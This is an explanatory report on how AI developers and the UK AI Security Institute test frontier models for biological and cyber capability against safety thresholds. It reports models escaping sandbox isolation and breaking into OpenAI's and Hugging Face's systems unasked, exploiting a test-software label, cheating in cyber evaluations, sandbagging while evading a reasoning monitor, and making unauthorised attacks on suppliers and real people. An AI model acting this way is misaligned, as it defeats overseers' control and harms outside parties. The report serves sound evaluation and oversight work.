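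The critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argues that misuse is relatively low-stakes when a model runs on the developer's own servers, because small-scale misuse will probably happen and be noticed before large-scale misuse, and the developer can then withdraw the model. The argument is good for a gradual rise in ordinary crime, but it is weaker at the Critical level, because an attacker who has collected zero-days can keep using them after losing access to the model. It doesn't apply to someone who has stolen the weights.

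Defences also change as models improve. If banks use models to find and repair their own security flaws, a model that would have been very dangerous to them last year may be less dangerous now. But a small water company with old equipment and no security staff may be no safer than before. These differences affect the remaining risk, which a developer has to assess separately from whether the model crosses the threshold.

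On balance, these arguments matter more for what a developer does after a model crosses a threshold than for whether the developer should have one. They favour trusted access over blanket refusals. A developer can make those choices without a threshold, but outsiders then have less basis for holding it accountable. The defensive benefits also do little to address the separate worry that the model might attack something without being asked.

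### Why cyber skill calls for safeguards against the model itself

OpenAI requires safeguards against misalignment, which is when a model acts against what its developers or users intend, for models rated High in cybersecurity. These must be in place before the company uses the model internally on a large scale, even if it never releases it. OpenAI does not list this requirement for models rated High in biology.

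A model with cyber skills and access to tools can act directly, whereas dangerous advice about pathogens generally requires a person with a laboratory to act on it. The computers such a model can most easily reach are the developer's own, including the sandboxes that confine it and the systems that monitor it. OpenAI warns that a model able to get past these could compromise the company's ability to track and reduce all the other risks. Failing to contain such a model could therefore also weaken OpenAI's protections against biological misuse.

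OpenAI's models did something close to this in July 2026. According to OpenAI, it was running internal cyber tests with reduced safeguards to measure the models' full ability. The models got around the controls meant to isolate them and broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure. They also broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, though nobody had told them to target it. Testing whether a model has crossed a cyber threshold can therefore be dangerous in itself.

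OpenAI's framework does not make it entirely clear when the extra requirement applies. OpenAI lists it for every model with High cyber capability, but says the danger arises when cyber skill is combined with "long-range autonomy", the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. The critic was unsure whether a model needs both for the requirement to apply. Elsewhere in the framework, OpenAI says it may require a report on misalignment safeguards for an autonomous model that is High or Critical in *any* tracked category. That could include a model that is High in biology, but OpenAI calls this requirement only a "potential response".

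The difference between biology and cybersecurity largely disappears at the Critical level. OpenAI says its approach to Critical models must withstand both malicious people and misaligned models. This makes sense for biology too, since one way a model can reach Critical there is by being able to make a biological threat without human help.

OpenAI expanded its monitoring of Astra before making a final determination on whether the model was Critical. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company already monitored training and tests in which its most capable models used tools. On 7 August, when it decided that Astra might be Critical, it extended the monitoring to every use of Astra with tools.

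## How do developers test for biological capability, and what have they found?

Developers rely on several kinds of indirect evidence about biological capability. These range from written questions, which a model can answer in minutes, to trials in which people spend weeks in a laboratory, some with a model and some without. The models of 2026 outscore most experts on written questions, but it is much less clear how much they help novices succeed in the laboratory. In the largest public trial, which tested models from mid-2025, novices with a model completed the work about as rarely as novices without one.

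### Knowledge and troubleshooting questions

OpenAI and Anthropic both use the Virology Capabilities Test from SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risk. Each of its 322 questions describes a laboratory situation, sometimes with a picture, and lists four to ten statements about it. A model gets credit only if it picks all the true statements and no false ones, so guessing rarely works. The 36 virologists SecureBio recruited averaged 22.1 per cent.

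OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the report published with the model, gives Astra's score as 56 per cent. Anthropic also measured 56 per cent for Claude Mythos 5, its most capable model in June 2026. Mythos 5.1 followed in September and scored 58 per cent on a slightly updated version of the test.

OpenAI's other three tests for the High threshold focus more on troubleshooting. In ProtocolQA, the model gets a common published procedure with a serious error in it, along with the failed result, and has to suggest a fix. Another test covers tacit knowledge, which people usually learn by doing the work or from someone who has. For TroubleshootingBench, scientists wrote down procedures they had used and added realistic mistakes. Those procedures are not online, so a model can't have memorised them.

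| Test | Questions | Expert bar | Astra's score | Score if refusals count as correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 322 | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| ProtocolQA, open-ended | 108 | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 60 | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 156 | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

The bar for the tacit-knowledge test is the score a group of experts would get by choosing its most common answer to each question. Each of the other bars is roughly the score that one expert in five would beat. Some bars are based on very few people's scores. For example, twelve scientists took TroubleshootingBench, so two or three of them largely determine its bar.

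Scores depend on how testers count refusals. On the tacit-knowledge test, the percentages imply that Astra answered 38 questions correctly and refused, or only partly answered, about 16. Astra falls below the expert bar if those 16 count as wrong, but scores 90 per cent if they count as correct, as OpenAI prefers. SecureBio's method of leaving out refused questions would give about 86 per cent.

OpenAI's method is cautious because someone who gets past a model's refusals might also get the answers. But a model can score higher under this method just by refusing more. OpenAI attributes most of the large changes in some of Astra's scores to safety training rather than new ability.

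Outsiders can check little of this. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared developers' reports and found that all of them gave too few sample questions and too little detail about elicitation. Developers have a good reason not to publish the questions, since future models could learn the answers, but that reason doesn't apply to most details of elicitation.

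### Why high scores no longer settle anything

A test is saturated when models do so well on it that it no longer shows differences between them. OpenAI suspects that its tacit-knowledge test is saturated and that TroubleshootingBench is close to saturation, and may retire both. In April 2026, SecureBio tested early versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and found that they outscored every expert on its fixed-question tests.

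These tests were most useful for showing that a model had not reached a threshold, because a model that scored 10 per cent was very unlikely to be able to guide a novice adequately. Once every new model scores 90 per cent, the tests can no longer show this, and a rise to 95 per cent adds almost no information.

By May 2025, better test scores meant Anthropic could no longer confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4 provided uplift to people with basic scientific training. It had not shown that the model did so, but it activated ASL-3 protections, its package of safeguards and security controls, as a precaution. OpenAI's treatment of Astra as High in biology is also precautionary, and the company writes that further laboratory studies might change its conclusion.

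For the Critical threshold, OpenAI has moved to tests that are harder to saturate. In four of them, Astra had to predict the results of laboratory experiments on proteins or viruses, mostly from unpublished data. It fell short of the bar on all four, including a test of protein function where it scored 0.40 against a bar of 0.60.

Those failures are some evidence that Astra is below Critical, but nobody knows exactly where the bars should be. OpenAI chose most of them after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and it acknowledges that the choice was difficult. It expects to change the methods and bars as it learns more.

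Two older tests, which OpenAI is retiring, show how such measurements can go wrong. In one, a model had to identify which of five candidate proteins would bind to a target, without being told how many were correct. Some unfinished versions of Astra worked out that only one was correct from a label in the test software that contained "single_true". In the other, a separate AI model graded DNA designs, so a better score might have meant only that Astra had learned to imitate the grader's mistakes.

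A low score is also weak evidence if the model is deliberately doing badly, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI told Astra to sandbag on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, and its accuracy fell from 84.8 to 68.9 per cent. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor that read its written reasoning caught fewer than 11 per cent of the deliberate errors, compared with nearly all of those made by the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was following instructions, so the experiment isn't evidence that it sandbagged on the biology tests. But OpenAI concedes that it probably couldn't reliably catch a model that did.

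### Expert red-teaming

In expert red-teaming, specialists try to get dangerous help from a model and then judge how good the help was. They can ask follow-up questions and notice mistakes that exams don't cover. They compare the model's help with their own sense of what a human colleague could have offered.

Anthropic has experts rate uplift from 0 to 4. A 0 means the model offers nothing useful beyond textbooks or a simple search, a 2 means it saves an expert meaningful time, a 3 means using it is like consulting a knowledgeable specialist, and a 4 means it offers rare insights of the kind a world-leading expert might have. According to Anthropic, biologists gave Mythos 5.1 a median score of 2. Two chemists found it comparable to a knowledgeable expert, and a third gave it a 0. No expert has yet given any Anthropic model a 4.

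The written comments are more informative than the scores. Reviewers of Mythos 5 praised its command of the literature and its ability to connect fields, but found that it over-engineered its designs and underestimated how much small failures add up over a long project. It sometimes identified a flaw in a request and carried the request out anyway. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* also describes limitations in judgement and perspective, so the weakness is not unique to Anthropic's models.

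MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* objects that Anthropic's judgement depends mostly on human-run tests that may have involved fewer than ten experts, with only three on the chemical side. When one of three chemists gives a model 0 and the others rate it as equal to a specialist, a fourth could easily change the overall impression. The ratings are also better evidence of how much a model helps experts than of how much it helps novices, who might not notice mistakes that an expert would catch.

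### Tasks the model carries out itself

Agentic tests give a model tools and hours of computing time to complete a longer task. They can reveal planning failures that single questions miss, but the work still takes place on a computer.

Anthropic tests models on two long virology tasks that require planning a complex process from start to finish. It counts a score above 0.80 as notable. Mythos 5 scored 0.77 and 0.91, and Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87. Anthropic does not think the 0.77 reflects a loss of ability compared with earlier models, which scored slightly higher. Mythos 5 wrote shorter answers and left out small steps that earn points.

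A task from the biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics has a much better human baseline. The model receives RNA sequences with measured scores but isn't told what the scores represent. It has to predict the scores of other sequences and design new ones that score highly. Dyno has given the task to 57 people from the top of the American job market for machine learning in biology, who had two to three hours to complete it. Mythos 5 beat the 90th percentile of this group at prediction, and one of its eight design attempts beat the best human. Anthropic calls this kind of skill necessary but insufficient for designing new biological sequences.

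SecureBio tested whether models could rebuild published AI tools for biology from the papers describing them. A version of Astra with its biology refusals removed reached 83 per cent of the published performance on six tasks, compared with 69 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Astra barely improved on its predecessor in a test of evading the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders. One of its answers received full marks, which SecureBio had never seen, but expert reviewers doubted that it would work efficiently or reliably.

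Anthropic plans to drop its own version of that test because it worries that the automatic grader may pass designs that would not work and reject some that would. Most agentic biology tests have this problem to some degree, because nobody builds the model's designs to check whether they work.

### Trials that end in a written plan

In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) listed only one of seven developers, Anthropic, as having reported a controlled uplift trial. In Anthropic's trial, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, using either basic internet resources alone or those resources and a Claude model without safeguards. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans.

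Anthropic ran a virology trial for Mythos Preview, the April 2026 predecessor of Mythos 5. According to *Section 2*, an online summary of the model's system card, the control group scored an average of 27 per cent, while Mythos Preview working as an agent scored 68 per cent. Plans that people made with its help had an average of 4.3 critical failures, down from 6.6 with an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, so a typical plan would still have failed in several places.

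In a test of Mythos 5, five three-person teams each developed a catastrophic scenario. Each team had a biologist with a doctorate, an operations expert and a skilled user of language models. The teams reported moderate to high uplift at most steps, but all five chose the same class of agent, and every plan had critical gaps. In a separate chemical trial, seven chemists with the model got significantly more uplift than three with only the internet, though ten people are too few to measure the size of that difference precisely.

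In one defensive exercise, six biologists, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to devise a way to protect crops from a hypothetical engineered disease. Three were plant-disease specialists and three were generalists. Two of the generalist teams outscored all three specialist teams. Graders estimated that the work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 may have cancelled out the specialists' advantage. The result is consistent with this, but every team had the model, so the exercise could not directly show how specialists without it would have compared. With only six teams, generalists would also take the top two places by chance one time in five if the two kinds of team were equally good.

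When Anthropic repeated the exercise with Mythos 5.1, using two specialist and three generalist teams, the specialists did slightly better. The graders still could not reliably tell which kind of team had written a plan, and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. The two exercises suggest that the model considerably narrows the gap between generalists' and specialists' written plans, at least in this field. The specialists in the second exercise still caught technical problems that the model had missed.

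### The randomised laboratory trial

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested how novices perform when they do the laboratory work themselves. From June to August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, attempted five tasks over up to 39 four-hour sessions. Together, the tasks stand in for making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The virus-production task used a type of virus that gene therapists use to deliver genes.

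The researchers randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet without AI models, and 77 to use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models had no safety classifiers to block their answers. Everyone had four hours of training in using language models before being assigned to a group. They then worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory, with only a goal for each task and an inventory that included materials they didn't need. They could try each task as often as they liked.

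The main measure, which the researchers had registered in advance, was completion of the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with models completed them (5.2 per cent), as did five of the 76 without (6.6 per cent). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62.

That interval is so wide that the model could have cut success by three quarters or more than doubled it. If 66 in every 1,000 novices succeed without a model, between about 16 and about 170 could succeed with one. By a standard calculation, researchers would need about 250 people in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6 per cent.

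Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues also combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that access to AI made success on a typical task like these 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62, and put the probability of at least some benefit at 85.5 per cent. For the three core tasks together, the estimate was 1.32, which would raise 66 successes per 1,000 to about 87.

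The trial neither shows meaningful uplift nor rules it out. The interval for a typical task includes 1 (no effect) and values below 1, which would mean that the models hindered participants. It also includes a doubling, which most people would call meaningful if the task were part of making a weapon. The result makes a very large effect, such as a tenfold increase, unlikely. Hong and colleagues chose the combined analysis after the trial, so it deserves somewhat less trust than the registered measure.

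Other results suggest a modest benefit. In the cell-growing task, 68.8 per cent of people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3 per cent of those without, a difference just short of statistical significance. Those with models also succeeded about six days sooner. The researchers divided the four tasks after the pipetting test into 22 steps, and for 21 of these, a larger share of the group with models completed the step. With more than eight weeks, some of that progress might have led to completed tasks, but we can't tell from the trial how much.

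### What laboratory skill adds to information

The models in the trial came from a generation that already outperformed experts on many biology tests. But someone can know how a procedure works and still contaminate the cells, misread what is under the microscope, or fail to notice for days that a step went wrong. Written advice also depends on the user describing the problem correctly, and a novice may not know which details matter. People in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because videos show what correct work looks like.

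The models' mistakes added to the difficulty caused by lack of practical skill. The models gave usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but for the cloning task, which involves assembling pieces of DNA, they often produced wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. People with models ordered materials sooner than people without them but were no more likely to order the right ones. Over the eight weeks, they became less confident that the models were helping them.

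A newer model that makes fewer mistakes with sequences would remove one of the obstacles seen in the trial, and the 2026 results suggest that models have improved at related work. Such a model would help less with unsteady hands or poorly described problems, though better interpretation of photographs might help when the description is poor. The developers' 2026 trials described above ended in written plans, so they can't show how much of the laboratory gap remains.

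The evidence therefore leaves a wide range of possibilities open for the main biology thresholds. The trial's control group had ordinary online resources but no AI, which is close to the baselines that developers use. The researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, which removed some obstacles, but a real attacker could take longer than eight weeks or work with others. I would not treat the trial as reassurance about the models of late 2026, but it is a good reason to distrust any estimate of uplift based only on test scores.

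### How Mythos 5 stayed below CB-2

In 2026, Anthropic placed Mythos 5 below CB-2, its threshold for novel weapons, but called this judgement "much less clear" than for earlier models. It wrote that Mythos 5 could probably speed up well-resourced expert teams working on novel biological weapons and "materially increase their chances of success".

The two statements are compatible because a model meets the current CB-2 threshold only if it can replace scarce expertise, not just help people who already have it. Anthropic might have found it harder to defend the same conclusion under the February 2026 wording, which required only significant help. The new wording had been in force for only a few weeks when Anthropic assessed Mythos 5.

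Anthropic's strongest evidence for crossing the threshold was the crop exercise. It also cited red-teamers who got work from the model that they would otherwise have sought from a specialist consultant. In a test of predicting which altered virus shells would assemble correctly, Mythos 5 kept performing well when Anthropic supplied misleading data, while earlier models did worse. Anthropic took this as a sign of better scientific judgement, and it thinks the model may already be able to replace world-class experts in a few areas.

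Against this, Anthropic gave most weight to two weaknesses. Mythos 5 recombined published ideas well but rarely produced one that reviewers considered new, and people needed expertise to separate its promising suggestions from speculation. It also had poor strategic judgement, accepting whatever framing the user gave it and presenting optimistic plans that reviewers repeatedly made it revise. Because of weaknesses like these, a team could still need a human specialist even if the model did everything else well.

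Anthropic added that models tend to do worse in real work than in tests, and that getting the best science out of them takes expertise in both the subject and the model. The second point is more persuasive for novices than for the team described in CB-2, which already has trained scientists and could afford to hire people who are good at using models, as Anthropic did for its crop exercise.

Anthropic also had no laboratory results before launch for the biological designs Mythos 5 produced, so its conclusion depends heavily on expert opinion of untested designs. The reviewers may have misjudged which ones would work.

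Anthropic reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.1 in September. The model almost never invented citations, but it sometimes misrepresented what real papers had found, an error that only a reader who knows the field would catch. It also gave confident figures that turned out to be guesses. It scored modestly better overall than Mythos 5 on automated tests, but biologists who had tested both models rated it no higher. Anthropic now considers the automated tests necessary but not sufficient for this decision.

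The red-teamers used an earlier version of Mythos 5.1 that lacked the usual refusals. Anthropic suspects that this version had worse judgement than the released model, and says this modestly lowers its confidence in the result. If Anthropic is right, the tests may have understated how much the released model could help someone who got past its safeguards.

Both decisions seem to be defensible interpretations of the current threshold, given the published evidence. They are much weaker as evidence that the models are safe in the hands of a capable team, and Anthropic didn't treat them as evidence of that. It restricted access to advanced biology in both models, even though neither had officially reached CB-2.

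## How do developers test for cyber capability, and what have they found?

Cyber tests can come much closer than biology tests to the ability that a threshold describes, because testers can let a model attack a computer set up for the purpose but can't let one make a pathogen. The tests range from short puzzles to attacks on simulated company networks and searches for unknown flaws in real software. By September 2026 many of the older tests had become too easy for the best models, and GPT-6 Astra had compromised a hardened browser and a hardened operating system in OpenAI's laboratory. The main public tests still don't include a security team that tries to stop the model.

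### Capture-the-flag exercises

In a capture-the-flag exercise, testers hide a piece of text, called a flag, in a system with a security weakness. The model passes if it finds the flag. For example, testers could put the flag among the private files of a mock hospital web server that doesn't screen visitors' requests. A program can check the answer, so testers can run many attempts with little effort.

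OpenAI used these exercises to assess High capability. In *Strengthening cyber resilience*, it reported that scores rose from 27 per cent for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76 per cent for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model, in November. By the time it released Astra in September 2026, OpenAI had retired the exercises because they were saturated.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, sorts its short cyber tasks into four difficulty levels. The easiest tasks suit a technical person with little security knowledge, and the hardest, called expert tasks, usually need ten or more years of experience. No model could complete an expert task before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed expert tasks 73 per cent of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

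Expert tasks are scarce, so small differences in these scores mean little. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, eight of the 70 tasks are at expert level, so each one is worth 12.5 percentage points of the expert score. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports expert scores of 71.4 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 68.6 per cent for Mythos Preview, which are too close to rank the two models.

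AISI also estimates the length of the longest tasks a model can complete 80 per cent of the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 it estimated every 4.7 months. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported in May that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had exceeded both trends.

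The same tasks no longer measure the best models well. Only six of them would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time. GPT-5.5 completed five every time, and completed the sixth after AISI lifted its limit on how much text the model could process.

Even a perfect score on such tasks would be weak evidence of whether a model could carry out a whole attack. Each task tests a narrow skill and reveals that there is something to find, and nobody is watching for intruders.

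### Simulated networks

A cyber range is a simulated network in which a model has to carry out a long attack. AISI's range "The Last Ones" has about 20 machines, and the attack has 32 steps, from looking around the network to taking it over completely. AISI estimates that an expert would need 20 hours to finish it. The model starts with access to the network, so the range doesn't test whether it could break in.

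In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the range, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. A later version of Mythos Preview finished the range in 6 of 10 attempts. It also finished a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on industrial equipment, in 3 of 10 attempts. The earlier version had got stuck in that range's ordinary office systems.

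In a long attack, a small improvement in a model's reliability at each step could double its completion rate. If all 32 steps were equally hard and the model had one try at each, a 96.3 per cent chance of succeeding at each step would let it finish 30 per cent of the time, and a 98.4 per cent chance would let it finish 60 per cent of the time. Real steps differ in difficulty and models can try again, so these figures are only illustrative.

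These two ranges had no active defenders, few defensive tools and no penalty for setting off alarms. In a real company, staff might notice the intruder partway through the attack and disconnect the compromised machine. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access. It said it could not tell whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

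By July, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 had nearly completed The Last Ones, according to The Decoder, so that range would also soon be too easy to measure further gains. Anyone can download open-weight models, and AISI found that the best of them, GLM-5.2, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. A full attempt at a range cost roughly $46 with GLM-5.2 and $85 with Claude Opus 4.6.

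### How much 3 and 6 out of 10 can tell us

A model that completes a range in 3 of 10 attempts may have a true success rate above or below 30 per cent. If the attempts are independent and each has the same chance *p* of success, the probability of exactly three successes is 120 × *p*³ × (1 − *p*)⁷, where 120 is the number of ways to choose which three attempts succeed. For *p* = 0.3, this is 27 per cent, so a model with a true rate of 30 per cent would usually have more or fewer than three successes.

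A 95 per cent confidence interval gives the true success rates that are reasonably compatible with a result. For 3 successes out of 10, the interval runs from 6.7 to 65.2 per cent. A model with a true rate of 6.7 per cent would have only a 2.5 per cent chance of getting three or more successes, and a model with a true rate of 65.2 per cent would have the same chance of getting three or fewer.

| Successes | Observed rate | 95% confidence interval |
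|---|---|---|
| 3 of 10 | 30% | 7% to 65% |
| 6 of 10 | 60% | 26% to 88% |

The intervals overlap heavily. If the two versions were equally good, the later one would still get six or more of their nine combined successes in 20 attempts about 18 per cent of the time by chance. The range results alone are therefore weak evidence that the later version was better, but its success on Cooling Tower makes a real improvement more likely.

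The uncertainty matters less when asking whether a model can do something at all. Three complete attacks show that Mythos Preview could finish this range without help, and an attacker who can make ten attempts may need only one success. But more attempts would not show how the model would perform against defenders, because the range has none.

### Exploit benchmarks and contamination

Some benchmarks give the model a software flaw and test only whether it can write a working exploit. ExploitBench uses 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. The model gets the source code, a short description of the flaw and the patch that fixed it. It earns credit for up to 16 milestones, and the last is making the program run any code the attacker chooses.

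OpenAI combined five attempts at each flaw. A model that reached eight milestones would score 50 per cent on that flaw, while one that gained full control in just one of the five attempts would score 100. Astra scored 100 per cent on the whole benchmark, even at the lowest reasoning effort tested, so it succeeded on every flaw at least once in five attempts, but not necessarily on every attempt.

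OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, presented this score as saturating the benchmark. The system card warned that contamination may have inflated the score, because Astra could have learned about old flaws from its training data. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw OpenAI gave it but gained control through a different published flaw in the same software, which it recalled. That would be just as useful to an attacker, but it is little evidence of how well Astra would do against software with no published flaws.

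OpenAI responded by building a new set of 20 serious V8 flaws that became public between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data ends. Astra gained control far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol while writing much less text. It also found and used two zero-days. These are more relevant to the Critical threshold than the score, because the benchmark starts from known flaws and so doesn't test for the unknown ones the threshold requires. All 20 flaws are in V8, so the set can't show how well Astra would do on other programs.

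Models can also score well by taking shortcuts that the testers didn't intend. In July 2026, AISI reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. The ExploitGym benchmark guards against this in its 869 challenges by running offline and having a second AI model check that the exploit used the intended flaw. For SEC-bench Pro, which tests whether models can find flaws, OpenAI replaced the public grading method because that method could not reliably identify which flaw a model had triggered.

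New, private questions prevent contamination, but a test that uses them can still become saturated. In SRE-Bench, models must work out what 262 compiled programs do without seeing the source code, which the benchmark's makers wrote privately. Astra solved 99.2 per cent of the challenges in at least one of four tries, so the test has almost no room left to measure a better model.

### Expert assessments of real software

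The most direct evidence for the Critical rating came from attacks on real products in a laboratory. OpenAI's experts gave Astra a goal, the product's source code, common research tools and web access, and allowed it to use up to 64 additional agents. The experts watched for safety problems and checked the results, but they could not suggest ideas or tell Astra where to look, which a human researcher working with a model would normally do.

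Astra's first working attack on the browser took 29 hours. The experts then realised they had given Astra a build without some of the protections in the public version. They asked it to adapt the attack to the public version, which took another 12 hours. The final attack escaped the browser's sandbox and ran commands on the computer.

Astra started with an ordinary user account and gained full control of the operating system within 12 hours, using a previously unknown flaw. This was a serious result, but an attacker would first need a way to run programs on the machine.

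OpenAI has not named either product, because some users may not have installed a fix yet. This is sensible, but until it does, outsiders can't check how well protected the products were. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* provides a partial check. Irregular, a security company that tests AI models, worked with OpenAI and ran its own tests. In its FrontierCyber suite, models attack current software and devices that contain no planted flaws.

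| Test | What the model has to do | GPT-5.6 Sol | Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Sandbox Bench | Break software like that used in OpenAI's internal systems | 1 of 22 | 10 of 22 |
| FrontierCyber | Attack real software and devices | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 |
| CyScenarioBench | Complete long, multi-stage attacks | 27% | 59% |
| Irregular's evasion tasks | Avoid defences | 51% | 52% |

Astra found zero-days in a widely used database system, a browser's JavaScript engine and an up-to-date mobile device. Irregular had switched off the browser's sandbox, so that attack alone would not have been enough to compromise an ordinary computer. Neither model solved any of the seven hardest challenges, and Irregular saw no successful attacks on "fully hardened targets".

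Astra's score on the evasion tasks barely changed, although its scores on almost all the other tasks improved greatly. Most public tests don't require a model to avoid detection, so they may overstate how much more dangerous Astra has become to organisations that monitor their networks closely.

### Does the evidence show "many hardened real-world critical systems"?

The first route to Critical requires working zero-day exploits "of all severity levels" in many such systems, without human intervention. The evidence for zero-day exploits is strong, since OpenAI and Irregular both reported them in several kinds of software. Astra also worked largely by itself. The experts noticed the missing browser protections and told it to try again, but they didn't help it find the answer.

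It is harder to establish whether the targets were "hardened". OpenAI describes its two targets that way, while Irregular says that Astra did not succeed against fully hardened ones. Both can be right, because they tested different products, may have given the model different amounts of time and computing power, and do not share a definition of "hardened". The official release of a major browser, with its sandbox on, would count as hardened by most ordinary standards.

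OpenAI described two successful attacks on hardened products, which is fewer than the "many" in the threshold. If it had picked two hardened products at random and Astra had broken both, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the share of such products Astra could break would run from 16 to 100 per cent. Even 16 per cent could amount to many products if the total is large, so the evidence is compatible with Astra meeting the threshold. But OpenAI did not say that it chose the products at random, and testers might well choose products they expect a model to break.

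The other results may not be enough to reach the number. The ten successes in Sandbox Bench add little, because OpenAI says its security does not depend on the software in that test. Many of Irregular's 86 successes may not count either, since some FrontierCyber challenges can be solved with a known flaw.

Browsers and operating systems are critical in the sense that hospitals, banks and governments depend on them. But if "critical systems" means the equipment that runs a power station, OpenAI's published evidence includes no successful attack on such equipment. OpenAI also does not report results by severity level, which a literal reading of "all severity levels" would require.

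On a strict reading, the published evidence does not establish that Astra qualified by this route. It shows a general ability to find and exploit unknown flaws in some of the best-protected consumer software, and that ability probably works on more than two products. OpenAI's conclusion is a reasonable inference from a small sample, and the company may have unpublished evidence for it.

### Zero Energy

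On 1 December 2026, AISI published results from a much harder range called Zero Energy. It simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research, with stronger security controls and no route the designers deliberately left open. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI spent five months on it and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it.

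Mathur reported in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6 Astra solved the simulation in all 11 attempts that ran to completion; an infrastructure fault ended one more. GPT-6.2 Astra, a later version, solved it in all 12 attempts. This gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of 74 to 100 per cent for its success rate, so luck is a much smaller concern here than with Mythos Preview's results. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved the simulation, although it had come close to completing The Last Ones.

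The typical successful attempt by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

Several features of the test made the attack easier. AISI had turned off the models' cyber safeguards. The network had automated protection, but no staff or AI system responded to alarms. One important Windows security feature was off because it did not work well in the simulation, and the machines lacked updates from September onwards. AISI had also made a configuration mistake that gave the models more access to internal systems than it intended. The models still had no passwords, but they did not have to break in from outside.

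Other features of the tests probably led them to underestimate the models' capability. AISI suggests that better supporting software, a bigger budget or human guidance could improve performance. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes AISI as calling the results "a floor, not a ceiling". The models also had no internet access, which a real attacker would have.

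Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which helped review the range's security design, warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, he adds that the result is not evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. But he thinks the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

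Zero Energy is more relevant to the second route to Critical, in which a model given a general goal devises and carries out a novel attack on hardened targets. AISI says the models, given only an objective, did original research and built their own tools to reach it, which AISI had not seen in its earlier ranges. But the objective was quite specific, and the target was a simulation. The result still supports OpenAI's September rating better than a third browser exploit would have, because it shows the model planning and completing an attack across a whole network.

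AISI had reason to keep the internet off, because agents with internet access had taken sustained action against real people during one of its cyber evaluations, as it disclosed in August. It paused its riskiest tests and resumed most of its work around 1 October with tighter internet controls and live monitoring, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). In September, AISI found that Astra carried out unauthorised attacks on software suppliers in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. Testing a model with everything a real attacker would have may therefore put outsiders at risk, but testing it with less may underestimate its capabilities.

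Zero Energy also did not measure how much a model helps a human attacker. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* describes a randomised trial of this question for AISI, in which 157 people attempted cyber challenges, half of them with AI tools. The trial ended in January 2026, before Mythos Preview and Astra appeared, so it cannot show how much those models would help.

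## Who decides that a threshold has been crossed, and how much proof is needed?

Developers decide for themselves whether their models have crossed a threshold. At OpenAI, the chief executive or someone they designate makes the final decision. At Anthropic, the chief executive shares the decision with the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the company's safety framework. Neither company waits for proof before adding safeguards. In most of the main cases since 2025 in which a developer added safeguards, it did so because it could not rule out that a model had crossed a threshold. In September 2026, OpenAI went further and concluded that GPT-6 Astra did meet the definition of Critical.

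### How OpenAI reaches a determination

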